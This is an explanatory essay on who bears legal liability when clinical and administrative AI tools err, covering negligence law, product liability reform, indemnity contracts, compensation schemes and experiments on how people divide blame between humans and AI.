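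Under these tests, overriding correct advice is not automatically negligent. Suppose the tool correctly outlines a bleed, but the radiologist mistakes it for a flaw in the image. The radiologist has met the standard of care if responsible radiologists would have read the scan the same way, and for logical reasons. But those radiologists would also have seen the tool's flag. If repeating the scan would have taken ten minutes, *Marriott* suggests that a court might find it illogical not to repeat it.

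Berz gives several reasons why a tool's better average performance does not settle the matter. The legal test is what a doctor could reasonably understand and act on, and published accuracy figures may not carry over to the doctor's own patients. She cites research in which machine-learning models for hospital use missed up to two-thirds of critical injuries. A tool that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform the doctor using it, and an average can hide poor results for some patients.

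A tool that is more accurate than radiologists on average can still be less accurate for some patients. Suppose a tool reads 950 of 1,000 head scans correctly, while an average radiologist reads 930 correctly. Of the 1,000 patients, 100 have metal clips from earlier surgery, and the tool reads 70 of their scans correctly while the radiologist reads 88.

This argument protects a doctor who has a reason to think the case is exceptional. It offers much less to one who simply distrusts machines, because routinely overriding a better tool will harm more patients than it helps. Berz cites Michael Froomkin and colleagues, who predicted in 2019 that malpractice law would eventually require doctors in some fields to use demonstrably superior machines. She accepts that a duty to follow a tool could arise, but only if:

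- using it is lawful and suits the patient;
- a body such as NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England, has endorsed it;
- the doctor can understand, in clinical terms, why it made the recommendation.

Even then, a doctor could depart from the recommendation with a clinically reasoned explanation. Courts already treat NICE guidance in much this way.

The last condition is the most debatable. Doctors prescribe drugs without knowing the details of the trials behind them, and Berz answers that drug regulation provides more assurance than AI testing does so far. If testing improved enough, a court might expect doctors to follow a tool that nobody could interpret. She also concedes that explanations of a tool's output can overwhelm doctors rather than help them. Courts have not adopted her requirement, which is a proposal for how they should develop the law.

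The case for protecting overrides under existing law is stronger because it depends only on *Bolam* and *Bolitho*, which the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce expects to keep applying. If Berz is right, English law already protects a doctor's reasonable override, though doctors will need better reasons to override tools as those tools improve and are endorsed.

English law may protect physicians who override AI better than the American guidance does. The FSMB writes that a physician's reason for disagreeing with AI should generally be that following it would breach the standard of care. Suppose two treatments are both acceptable and the tool recommends the one the physician likes less. The physician may choose either under *Bolam*, but would generally lack a good enough reason to disagree with the tool under the FSMB's wording.

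Doctors must also use independent judgement when they follow a tool's advice. Berz considers reliance on an endorsed tool reasonable at first sight, but a doctor may be negligent in using it outside its intended purpose or on a group of patients it hasn't been tested on. If the tool highlights an area of a scan that doesn't fit its own diagnosis, the doctor should investigate. She also warns that using a tool to sort the list of scans waiting to be read does not excuse a radiologist who misses something, so in the brain-scan case an unflagged scan still needs a proper reading.

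### The learned intermediary

Product liability law in the United States often assumes that a doctor will exercise this judgement. A maker ordinarily has to warn the people who use its product. Under the learned intermediary rule, the maker of a prescription drug or medical device meets that duty by adequately warning the doctor, who then weighs the risks for the individual patient. If the warning to the doctor was adequate, the patient cannot win by showing that the maker never warned the patient. A federal appeals court used the phrase "learned intermediary" in *Sterling Drug v. Cornish* (1966), a case about a drug that had damaged a patient's eyesight.

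The rule concerns warnings, so it does not generally excuse a badly designed product. In *Perez v. Wyeth* (1999), New Jersey's highest court also refused to apply it where a company had advertised a contraceptive directly to patients, because the company had not relied on the doctor alone to inform them. English law has no separate rule like this, but in *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), a case about a hip implant, the judge accepted that a surgeon's role as intermediary could be relevant to whether a product was defective.

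A developer could use the learned intermediary rule to argue that the radiologist knew the tool could err and that the patient relied on the radiologist. The rule's application to diagnostic software is less settled than its application to drugs, and lawsuits such as *Sampson v. HeartWise*, over heart-screening software, are only beginning to test who answers for such programs. The rule makes sense only if the intermediary is well informed. If the radiologist is warned that the tool often misses thin bleeds in patients over 65, they can look harder at such a patient's scan, whereas a warning that "outputs may contain errors" shifts responsibility to the radiologist without giving them anything to act on. Even a good warning is useless if the developer sends it to the hospital's purchasing department and nobody passes it on.

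### Decisions an official may not hand over

Public law also imposes a duty to decide. When a statute leaves a choice to an official, that official may not let someone else make it unless the law allows this. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), the housing minister refused a company permission to dig gravel on farmland because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal because he had in effect let the agriculture minister decide. Officials may still follow policies. In *British Oxygen v Board of Trade* (1970), the House of Lords allowed a department to apply a general rule as long as it would listen to anyone with something new to say.

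By analogy, a benefits officer may take a program's risk score into account, but should not treat it as the answer to a question the law leaves to the officer. Suppose the law lets the agency waive a debt that would cause hardship. Software can add up the warehouse worker's wages without affecting that discretion. But if the officer confirms every debt on the screen without considering hardship, nobody has exercised the discretion.

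Parliament can change who decides. The Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make many British benefits decisions, provided that an officer is responsible for its operation. A claimant challenging such a decision could not win merely by showing that no human made the calculation, but could still argue that the result was wrong or that the agency ignored something it had to consider.

Insisting on a human decision does not always help the citizen. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Australian tax office sent a man a letter, generated by ordinary template software, that appeared to accept a lump sum to settle his debt, including interest. Two of the three judges held that the letter was not a decision to waive the interest because no official had gone through the mental process of deciding, so the tax office could still pursue it.

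When a claimant wins, the court usually quashes the decision and the agency has to make it again. Public law therefore gives the claimant a properly considered decision without making one employee answer for a bad system.

### Responsibility without control

Lawton and colleagues object that clinicians should not bear responsibility for errors they cannot control. Defenders of this view reply that a clinician's duty is to use the tool reasonably, not to guarantee its output. English negligence law has long drawn this distinction. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), two patients were paralysed after anaesthetic became contaminated through invisible cracks in its glass containers. The hospital was not liable because nobody knew of the danger at the time of the operations. A radiologist who checks a scan carefully and is misled by an undetectable fault is in much the same position.

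This reply supports the General Medical Council's wording better than the FSMB's. A doctor can be responsible for a decision even if the patient comes to harm through nobody's fault. Accountability for "any harms that occur" sounds closer to a guarantee, although the FSMB goes on to judge physicians by the standard of care.

The reply fails when the institution has made it impossible to use the tool reasonably. Suppose an agency expects a benefits officer to clear 90 files in a seven-and-a-half-hour day. Checking the wage records properly takes 20 minutes per file, so the officer could check at most 22. The officer would have to sign off the rest without a proper check, and the manager who set the target would have more control over the resulting errors than the officer. A radiologist also cannot allow for a weakness in the tool that the developer or hospital has kept quiet about, and an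 officer whose manager punishes overrides has little freedom to depart from its recommendations. Even with enough time and authority, people often find it hard to spot a machine's mistakes.

According to Clyde & Co, the UK taskforce thinks that a professional's poor understanding of an AI tool is likely to support a finding of negligence. Such a finding would be fair to a doctor who ignored available training, but much less fair to one whose hospital required the tool and provided no training. In the second case, the hospital may also be liable. Refusing to use the tool might be the careful choice, but it could put the doctor's job at risk.

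British policymakers have accepted part of this objection. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026), which advised the UK government, wanted contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers to set out who controls which risks. The aim was partly to avoid frontline staff being "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities" without support, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. The government accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations in October, according to Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026). Such contracts could give clinicians more of the information and support they need, but making a hospital responsible for training does not give its radiologists more time to read each scan.

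Even where the reply succeeds, the injured patient may be unable to win a claim against the clinician. If the radiologist used the tool reasonably and the tool was wrong, Clyde & Co expects the defence to argue that there was no breach. If that argument is accepted, the patient would have to seek compensation from the hospital, under its own duty of care, or from the developer.

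## The view that developers, hospitals and agencies should answer

Doctors' organisations and some lawyers think an injured patient should be able to claim against the hospital or the developer from the start, because liability should fall on those who can know about a risk and reduce it. This idea has a long history in the economics of law. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, since they would then have a reason to prevent the next one.

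### Who could have known about the missed bleeds

Suppose the tool in the brain-scan case misses 10 per cent of bleeds overall, but 30 per cent of thin bleeds in patients over 65. A radiologist who reads 2,000 head scans a year might see ten of these thin bleeds, of which the tool misses three. That is weak evidence of a problem, because a tool that missed only 10 per cent of them would still miss three or more out of ten about 7 per cent of the time. The radiologist also learns only of the misses they catch or hear about later.

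Suppose that 100 such radiologists use the tool. Together they see 1,000 thin bleeds in older patients, and the tool misses 300. Its overall miss rate would predict 100, and the difference is too large to be chance. But the developer can count the misses only if hospitals report what later happened to their patients, so once the tool is in use, the developer and the hospitals need each other to find the weakness. Before selling the tool, the developer could have found the weakness alone by testing it on enough older patients.

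Whoever chose the tool's final cut-off should be able to justify the number of missed bleeds it allows. The hospital alone controls the workload. If it allows three minutes for a scan that needs six, it makes it more likely that the radiologist and the tool will both miss a bleed, however good the tool is. The developer can publish the error rate for older patients, and the hospital can make sure the radiologist sees it. That leaves the radiologist responsible for reading the scan properly in the time available and reporting any errors they notice.

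Several parties would therefore often share liability for one missed bleed. It is unclear how the principle applies when no reasonable test would have revealed the weakness, which is the kind of case that interested Matthias. Supporters of strict liability (liability without proof of carelessness) would still make the developer pay, because it profits from the tool and can spread the cost across its customers. That argument is about who can best bear a loss, so it would hold even if nobody deserved blame.

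### The American Medical Association's proposals

In late October 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) published a framework for clinical AI liability that gives separate responsibilities to physicians, developers and the healthcare organisations that deploy the tools. It built on the AMA's recent guidance for organisations that use clinical AI (Muoio, 2026, *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*). The AMA's reason is that physicians control too little of a tool's design and use to be the barrier between the tool and the patient (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*).

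The AMA's test for dividing responsibility is close to Calabresi's. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) reports that the AMA would hold accountable the party best able to understand a tool's risks and to prevent or reduce the harm.

Two weeks later the AMA adopted a policy that would protect physicians more directly. The association called for federal and state laws to shield physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). The patient would bring a claim against the manufacturer or vendor, and possibly against a health system that required the tool, instead of suing the physician for malpractice.

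In one of the AMA's examples, a system bases a plausible treatment recommendation on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. The physician may have no way to check what information the system used. The argument for protecting the physician is strong in such a case, because even a careful reader would see nothing wrong with the recommendation.

The words "as intended" are harder to apply to the brain-scan tool. The developer normally writes the statement of intended use. If it instructs radiologists to check every scan independently, it can argue that a radiologist who missed a visible bleed did not follow the instructions and so loses the protection. If the words mean only that the radiologist used the tool on the right kind of scan, they could protect a radiologist who barely looked at the scan. Lawmakers who base a law on the policy would have to choose between these readings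 or find one in between.

Under the policy, hospitals, health systems, insurers and technology vendors would be responsible for harmful errors that result from a tool they required physicians to use. This covers doctors who would risk their jobs by refusing to use it. But hospitals can make a tool unavoidable without formally requiring anyone to follow it. In the brain-scan case, the tool reorders the reading list for everyone, so a radiologist who ignores its outlines still reads the scans in the new order. If the tool puts a patient with a bleed at the bottom of the list, the radiologist may read that scan carefully but too late.

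The AMA also wants laws requiring AI companies to disclose their products' limitations and performance data and to carry adequate liability insurance. The right to sue a small company is of little use if the company has no money or insurance. An insurer would also have a reason to ask how well the company had tested its product before covering it.

### Treating AI tools as products

Medical Protection's *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) similarly calls on the UK government to classify AI systems as products subject to strict liability. The Medical Protection Society, which trades as Medical Protection, is a member-owned organisation that supports more than 300,000 doctors and other healthcare professionals in the UK and other countries.

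The report includes two invented cases. In one, a GP follows an AI tool's advice and raises the dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, for a 69-year-old woman who has recently had diarrhoea and vomiting. A week later she is in hospital with a gastrointestinal bleed that requires surgery and intensive care. In the other, a tool finds nothing on a 64-year-old man's chest X-ray. This reassures the radiologist, who reports no significant abnormality. Six months later, further scans show lung cancer that has spread to the man's bones.

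Medical Protection thinks the developer should share liability with the doctor in both cases, and worries that under current UK law the doctor could bear all of it. But each doctor had some chance to catch the problem, since a stomach upset can strengthen warfarin's effect, and a second look at the X-ray found an abnormality that should have led to further tests. The cases support sharing liability with developers better than they support the AMA's shield for physicians.

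Both organisations represent doctors, so one would expect them to favour rules that move liability away from doctors. Medical Protection also helps its members with negligence claims, and among the benefits of reform it lists lower claims costs for the NHS and for clinicians who arrange their own cover. Its other main argument, whose merit does not depend on who makes it, is that liability would give developers a stronger reason to design and test their tools carefully.

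The Law Commission, which advises the British government on law reform, has since made a similar proposal. In October 2026 its *Product liability* consultation provisionally proposed defining software and AI as products, even when a customer downloads them. Under the proposals, if a claimant faced exceptional difficulty with evidence, a court could presume that the product was defective unless the defendant showed otherwise. The consultation runs until 14 January 2027, and the commission expects to publish its final report late that year. Parliament would then have to change the law.

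The European Union is much further ahead with its revised Product Liability Directive, a 2024 law that covers software. According to Medical Protection, courts judging whether an AI product is defective can consider how it learns after sale, how its maker updates it and how it interacts with users. When technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume it if it is at least probable. Someone who substantially modifies a product after sale can also be liable, so a hospital that retrains a scan-reading tool on its own patients' data might take on some of the maker's liability.

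Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December, a date that a recent correction moved by one day, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. Several countries may be late, since only about a third had published draft bills by June, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). A scan-reading tool that a hospital bought in 2025 will generally stay under the old rules, unless it is later modified so substantially that it counts as a new product. Medical Protection expects the directive to apply in Northern Ireland too, under the post-Brexit trade arrangements. Patients in Belfast would then have a clearer claim than patients in London.

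The European Commission proposed a second directive in 2022 to help people sue over AI when someone was at fault. It would have let judges order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally did so that October. The directive that survived mainly covers companies that make, modify or supply products, so a patient suing a hospital for allegedly overworking its radiologist still depends on national negligence law.

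Even when product liability covers software, the patient must show a defect, and a tool can miss a bleed without being defective. Suppose the developer truthfully says that its tool finds 45 of every 50 bleeds. If a patient's bleed is one of the five it misses, a court may decide that nobody was entitled to expect better, because the developer disclosed the error rate. The patient's claim is much stronger if the tool does worst on older patients and the developer did not disclose this. Product liability is therefore likely to work better against hidden weaknesses than against ordinary mistakes.

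In the United States, product liability is mainly state law, and courts have disagreed over whether software is a product. But in *Lowe v. Cerner*, a federal appeals court let a design claim over ordinary hospital software proceed. Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has prevented defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation or point to someone else's fault, and the law does not set how liability is divided among the developer, the hospital and the doctor. A 2025 Texas law, SB 1188, requires clinicians who use AI for diagnosis to review the records it creates.

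### Contracts that move the loss back

In an indemnity clause, one party to a contract promises to cover the other's losses. Suppose a court orders a hospital and a developer to pay an injured patient £400,000 each. If the hospital agreed in its licence to indemnify the developer against claims arising from clinical use, the developer can recover its £400,000 from the hospital. The developer then loses nothing except perhaps some reputation, even though the court found it liable.

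The AMA's framework targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts (Bruce, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, 2026). In Ireland, Medical Protection told the health-standards authority that AI providers sometimes limit or exclude responsibility for how their systems perform, and called this a significant issue in practice (Law Society of Ireland, *Liability 'gap' in AI health guidance*, 2026). Bettelheim reports that in an Alabama lawsuit over a death after heart screening, the software developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors.

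Some buyers can refuse such terms. NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* advises buyers to "take advantage of the buyer's market" by bargaining for indemnification, adequate insurance for the developer, help with monitoring and an exemption from disclaimers in the terms of use. Healthcare providers may also want the developer to cover claims that a tool is biased against some patients, which ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care* recommends addressing expressly in indemnity clauses. Vendors may resist broad promises. A large hospital group can threaten to buy elsewhere, but a psychiatrist who pays a monthly subscription probably has to accept the standard terms.

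*Clinical AI liability lands on you, not the vendor* (2026), a KevinMD opinion article, argues that sweeping disclaimers suited software that scheduled appointments but not software that "writes a suicide risk assessment". It advises investors to ask founders how they divide liability with clinicians, because a founder who can only point to a disclaimer has probably not thought about how the product could fail.

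The EU directive prevents developers from using contracts to limit what they owe an injured person. Medical Protection reads this as also banning them from diluting responsibility through contracts with clinicians and healthcare organisations. But the ban protects the injured person's claim, and does not clearly stop a developer from paying the patient and then recovering the money from a hospital that agreed to indemnify it. Lawmakers who want developers to bear some of the cost may need to restrict that recovery too.

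### Ways to compensate the patient

Product liability and employer liability both require someone to investigate what went wrong. Shared risk pools and no-fault schemes would pay some patients without settling who was to blame.

| Route | What the patient must show | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer liability | An employee's carelessness caused the harm | The hospital or its insurer | The claim fails if the clinician acted reasonably, unless the hospital breached a duty of its own |
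| Product liability | A defect in the tool caused the harm | The developer, or sometimes an importer or modifier | An error within the tool's stated accuracy may not be a defect |
| Shared risk pool | The harm meets the pool's rules | A fund supported by developers and healthcare providers | Equal contributions weaken the reward for safety |
| No-fault scheme | Treatment caused an injury that the scheme covers | A public fund or compulsory insurance | Compensation alone may not reveal or correct the cause |

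In *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision-making* (2020), Helen Smith and Kit Fotheringham argued that under the law of England and Wales a clinician would probably be liable for letting a defective AI output reach a patient, even though the software company had also shaped the decision. They thought the company should owe the patient a duty of care too. As an alternative to negligence claims, they proposed a risk pool that would use insurance to share responsibility between clinicians and software companies and to pay patients quickly. In *Accidental injustice* (2024), they argued that lawmakers should settle these arrangements before hospitals adopt the technology.

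The effect on safety depends on how the pool charges its members. Suppose two developers each supply a tool for a million scans a year. The first tool leads to 10 successful claims and the second to 30, and each claim costs the pool £250,000, so the pool pays £10 million in total. If it charged both developers equally, each would pay £5 a scan, and the safer developer would subsidise the other. If it charged them by claims, they would pay £2.50 and £7.50 a scan. Charging by claims rewards safety, but the pool needs several years of claims to tell whether a tool's high claims are due to danger or chance, and the developer may have replaced its model by then.

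New Zealand has the best-known no-fault scheme. Its Accident Compensation Corporation, a public body, covers injuries caused by treatment, including some caused by a failure to diagnose or by faulty equipment. In return, patients generally cannot sue for compensatory damages. If the brain-scan case happened there, the woman would have to show that the missed bleed led to an injury the scheme covers, but not that the radiologist was careless or the tool defective.

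A no-fault scheme removes much of the pressure to find a defendant, but people can still be blamed. Patients in New Zealand can complain separately to the Health and Disability Commissioner, who may criticise a clinician or a hospital. The radiologist could therefore remain the easiest person to blame, even though the patient can be paid without a lawsuit. Someone would also need to examine payments across hospitals, because a fund that pays 300 patients one at a time might never connect their cases to the same fault in a tool.

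### Making an agency answer

Most of these routes would not help the warehouse worker in the overpayment case. UK product liability law currently covers only injury and certain damage to property, and the EU directive does not cover purely financial loss either. There is also no reason for a patient-compensation fund to cover him. The officer is unlikely to owe him damages, so only the agency can realistically answer for the wrong debt.

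The agency is also the party that could most easily have prevented the error. It joined the databases, designed the screen and set the officer's daily target. It can search its files for other people whose wages the system counted twice, which neither the officer nor the worker can do. A contractor that built the system may share the fault, but the agency can pursue the contractor itself instead of leaving thousands of claimants to do so.

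Individual appeals give the agency little financial reason to act. Suppose the system wrongly charges 1,000 people £900 each, and 100 of them appeal and win. The agency refunds £90,000 and keeps £810,000. To follow the principle, it would have to reopen all 1,000 cases at its own expense once it learned of the fault. It might also have to pay compensation for the harm the debts caused, because a refund only returns money it should never have collected.

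### Objections from developers, device makers and hospitals

Developers' main objection is that more liability would make useful tools scarcer or more expensive. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), the economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied a sharp rise in liability risk for US companies that supplied polymers for medical implants. Patents for implants fell substantially as a result, even though the suppliers, not the implant makers, faced the new risk. By analogy, a company that sells a general-purpose AI model might stop supplying hospitals if it were liable for every medical tool that others built on it.

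A second study by the same economists complicates the AMA's position. *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017) reported that US state laws limiting healthcare providers' liability were associated with fewer medical device patents. One explanation is that doctors who face fewer claims have less reason to buy devices that make treatment safer. If that also applies to AI, shielding physicians could reduce demand for the safer tools that developer liability is supposed to encourage. Neither study concerned AI, and patent counts are an imperfect measure of benefit to patients.

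In the 1980s, lawsuits led several American vaccine makers to leave the market. Congress responded in 1986 by creating a no-fault compensation programme, funded by a tax on each dose. This history supports the warning about innovation, but it also shows that lawmakers can protect supply without leaving injured patients to sue doctors.

Another objection is that developers cannot control how people use their tools. A hospital might run software designed for adults on children's scans, or raise the cut-off to reduce false alarms. NSO's list of reasons for error includes clinicians failing to follow correct output and poor integration into clinical work, as well as wrong output from the model. The objection is sound against a rule that makes the developer pay for everything, but weaker against one that divides liability according to control, since the hospital would then answer for changing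 the cut-off. The developer should still expect predictable misuse, such as a tired radiologist glancing at an unflagged scan.

Opponents also worry that clinicians will check less carefully if someone else pays for their mistakes. Most English hospital doctors already have damages paid for them, and Frakes and Gruber's study of military hospitals found no measurable harm from immunity to lawsuits. Moving the cost of compensation may therefore do little harm if clinicians still have to explain their decisions. The worry is stronger for hospitals, because if the developer always paid, a hospital could save money by giving radiologists less time per scan and leave the developer to pay for the additional misses.

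According to Bettelheim, hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how well the systems perform, because hospitals find it hard to identify flaws in software they cannot inspect. Hospitals might also object that the AMA's rule on required tools could discourage good practice, because a hospital that required a life-saving tool would take on more liability than one that let each doctor decide. A law could avoid this by making the hospital liable for careless selection and monitoring, but not simply for requiring the tool.

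AdvaMed, the trade group for American device makers, wants the Food and Drug Administration to keep its existing approach to evaluating devices that use generative AI. It opposes monitoring after sale that adds burdens regardless of a product's risk. Some tools probably need little monitoring, but a tool that looks for bleeding in the brain is risky enough to justify monitoring even by AdvaMed's reasoning. Without follow-up across many hospitals, its failures on thin bleeds in older patients may go undiscovered. The agency's rules also leave out much healthcare AI because they cover only software that meets the legal definition of a medical device.

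The lawyer Fiona Phillips (2026) replied directly to Medical Protection's report in *Doctors, Bots And The Buck*, arguing that negligence law is flexible enough for a court to examine everyone in the supply chain. The court could find against both a hospital that deployed a tool irresponsibly and a manufacturer that exaggerated its effectiveness. Phillips thinks someone in the hospital's procurement team surely owes the patient and the doctor some duty to assess the tool. A patient who could claim only against the manufacturer might find that it was insolvent or based abroad.

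Phillips concedes that the outcomes of negligence claims are hard to predict while courts have decided so few cases on medical AI. Product liability would make the developer's position clearer, but would not deal with problems in a hospital's workload or training. The two routes cover different failures, and patients often cannot know at the start which failure harmed them, so they would benefit from having both routes.

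### AI agents and malpractice insurance

AI agents, which carry out a series of actions without asking a person to approve each one, are making the dispute more urgent. Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, described "a standoff" in October 2026 between health systems and leading AI companies over who will control the agents and take responsibility for them. At a conference Tanner reported on, Anderson said that healthcare providers in most US states are liable when something goes wrong while they are using an AI tool. Hospitals are particularly worried that an agent could act outside their protected systems and expose patients' private information.

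Tanner's account omits the AI companies' side of the dispute. The companies could reasonably reply that the hospital decides which records an agent can open and which actions it can take. The hospital could answer that it cannot predict what the agent will do with that access. Both points may be true of the same incident. Under the principle that responsibility follows control, the hospital would answer for giving an agent unnecessary access, and the developer would answer for an agent that evaded limits the hospital had set properly.

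Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts across the United States are concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does. That is compatible with Anderson's account, because a hospital that deploys an agent could be one of those companies. Hilbert's claim does not settle how much the hospital can recover from the developer.

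Some AI companies have started to accept part of the risk. Doctronic, which is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah, has obtained malpractice insurance. Anderson said the state was considering shared liability, and took the insurance as a possible sign that more technology companies would agree to share liability, especially for semi-autonomous uses. But renewing a prescription is a fairly narrow task, and an insurer may charge far more to cover an agent that diagnoses patients, or refuse to cover it. If insurance became compulsory, as the AMA wants, a company that could not get coverage could not sell its agent to hospitals.

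## Whom people blame in experiments

Elish claims that people tend to blame the operator closest to a failure, whereas Hohenstein and Jung's texting experiment suggested that people shift some of the blame to the machine. Researchers have tested these ideas mainly with vignettes, which are short invented stories. They vary a detail in the story and ask readers who was responsible. Some results support Elish's claim and others do not, but they conflict less than they seem to because the experiments often compare different things.

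### What the experiments compare

If the radiologist and the tool in the brain-scan case both miss a bleed, a researcher could study whom people blame by making several comparisons.

| Comparison | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| A radiologist working alone and software working alone | Whether people judge the same mistake differently when a machine makes it |
| A radiologist with the tool and a radiologist working alone | Whether adding the tool changes the radiologist's blame |
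| A radiologist with the tool and a radiologist with a human colleague | Whether a tool takes on as much of the blame as a colleague would |
| The radiologist and the tool in the same case | Which of them people blame more |

Suppose readers give a radiologist 90 points of blame out of 100 for missing a bleed alone, 50 for missing one with a human colleague, and 62 for missing one with an AI tool. A researcher could then correctly report that AI reduces the radiologist's blame by 28 points compared with working alone, or that it increases the blame by 12 points compared with working with a colleague.

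The rating scale also affects the results. Some researchers use a slider with the human at one end and the machine at the other, so participants can blame one more only by blaming the other less. Others ask participants to rate each party separately, which lets them blame both heavily, blame neither, or blame the hospital as well.

Many earlier experiments compared a human acting alone with a machine acting alone. In 2016, Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, told people about a runaway train in a coal mine. A repairman, a robot or a stationary AI either diverted the train, killing one miner to save four, or let it run on. People blamed the repairman more for diverting the train and the robot more for doing nothing, but only when pictures showed a mechanical-looking robot rather than a humanoid one. The experiment shows that people will blame a machine, but it offers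 little evidence of how they would divide blame between a radiologist and a tool, because the repairman, robot or AI always made the decision alone.

### Loan officers with an AI teammate

Some of the strongest evidence that AI draws blame towards people comes from four vignette studies about bank lending, with 1,801 participants in total, reported in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, April 2026). Each participant read about an employee who decided on loan applications with either an AI system or a human colleague. An audit then found that the team had made an error, but nothing in the story indicated which teammate had caused it. Participants divided responsibility between the two on a slider from 0 to 100.

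| Study (people) | Error | Employee in the story | Employee's share with AI | Employee's share with a colleague | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (302) | Discriminatory lending | The participant | 47.8 | 40.8 | 7.0 |
| 2 (602) | Falsified financial information | Someone else | 64.6 | 51.4 | 13.2 |
| 2 (602) | Wrong file numbers | Someone else | 65.0 | 53.8 | 11.1 |
| 3 (296) | Loans too large to repay | The participant | 58.9 | 48.5 | 10.4 |
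| 4 (601) | Discriminatory lending | Someone else | 64.1 | 55.1 | 9.0 |
| 4 (601) | Discriminatory lending | The participant | 55.6 | 45.3 | 10.3 |

The paper also gives the largest gap as 14.2 points, because it reports one of the underlying averages as both 64.6 and 65.6. The smallest gap, in Study 1, is the least certain, since chance alone would produce one that large about 4 per cent of the time. In that study, participants paired with an AI assigned slightly more than half of the responsibility to the AI. In all four studies, participants took more responsibility when working with an AI than with a colleague, though not always most of it.

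Nyilasy and colleagues think the cause is that people see an AI as less autonomous than a human. An AI seems to follow rules and limits set by others, so the employee appears to be the one free to question or change a decision. In Study 2, participants also rated which teammate had more freedom to plan the work and to decide without consulting anyone. The employee scored about 70 out of 100 when paired with an AI and about 53 when paired with a colleague. This difference statistically accounted for 5.3 points of an average gap of 12.2.

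More than half of the gap therefore needs another explanation. The order of the questions also weakens the evidence. Participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so some may have rated the employee as freer in order to justify the answer they had just given. Varying how much freedom the AI has in the story would test the idea more directly.

Study 3 tested whether working with an AI threatens people's sense of worth and so leads them to take responsibility for errors. Participants with an AI teammate did not feel significantly more threatened, and those who felt threatened took less responsibility. Study 4 tested whether people assign the AI less responsibility because it seems to lack a mind. Participants rated the AI lower than a colleague on abilities such as telling right from wrong, but these ratings did not predict how they divided responsibility.

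Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister their studies, meaning they did not publicly commit to their predictions and analysis in advance, but they did share their data and code. All four stories take place in one bank, and none involves a patient or a benefits claimant. Participants used one of the three sliders in Study 2 to show who should take most of the punishment, and they may have chosen the employee only because nobody can punish software.

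The slider also let participants blame only the two teammates, not the bank's managers or the company that built the AI, so the studies cannot test Elish's claim that parties with more control escape blame. They do support the narrower claim that people assign a smaller share of the blame to a machine than to a human colleague in the same role. This suggests that replacing a human second reader with an AI tool could increase the radiologist's share of the blame for a missed bleed, even if the scan and the radiologist's reading were the same.

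### Two drivers who both fail

Researchers had found a similar pattern years earlier with cars. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) described cars that killed a pedestrian while two drivers shared control. One steered, and the other watched and could intervene. Either could be a human or a machine. Readers rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility, and the researchers combined the ratings of a machine driver with those of the company behind it.

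In some stories, the steering driver was on a safe course and the other driver wrongly swerved into a pedestrian. Readers mainly blamed the driver who made the mistake, and they blamed humans and machines about equally for it. In other stories, the steering driver headed for the pedestrian and the other driver failed to intervene. When a human and a machine were both at fault in this way, readers in the first study blamed the human about 17 points more than the machine.

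The gap arose mainly because readers blamed the steering machine less when its partner was human. Its average score was 57 when a human failed to intervene and 68 when a second machine failed to intervene, although the steering machine behaved identically in both cases. Nyilasy and colleagues' slider cannot be used to separate extra blame for the human from reduced blame for the machine, and the car results suggest that reduced blame for the machine may be the larger part.

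In the brain-scan case, a miss by both the human and the tool closely resembles a case in which two drivers both fail, so people might blame the tool and its developer too little. A human who overrides correct advice is much like a driver who wrongly takes over from a machine on a safe course, and would receive about as much blame as a machine that made the same mistake.

The pattern has exceptions. In a third study, where the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five, Awad and colleagues found no significant difference in blame between humans and machines. Readers did not think the machines were less competent, so low expectations of the technology do not explain the general tendency to blame machines less. These experiments are more than eight years old, and people who now use AI every day may judge it differently.

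### Advisers and independent machines

People can blame an AI adviser as much as a human one. In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), 200 people read about judges in Florida who took advice from either an AI program or another judge on whether to release defendants before trial, and who always followed it. Participants rated human and AI advisers as similarly blameworthy and similarly liable to compensate anyone harmed. They rated the human advisers as having more authority, skill and responsibility for carrying out the task. In a second experiment, 194 people read about bail decisions made by a human or an AI, and again blamed the two about equally.

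This does not necessarily contradict the banking studies, in which an AI bore less responsibility than a colleague, because participants here rated only the adviser, not the judge who took the advice. A judge might receive more blame for following an AI than for following a human, even if the two advisers were blamed equally. Participants could also blame the AI without blaming a person less.

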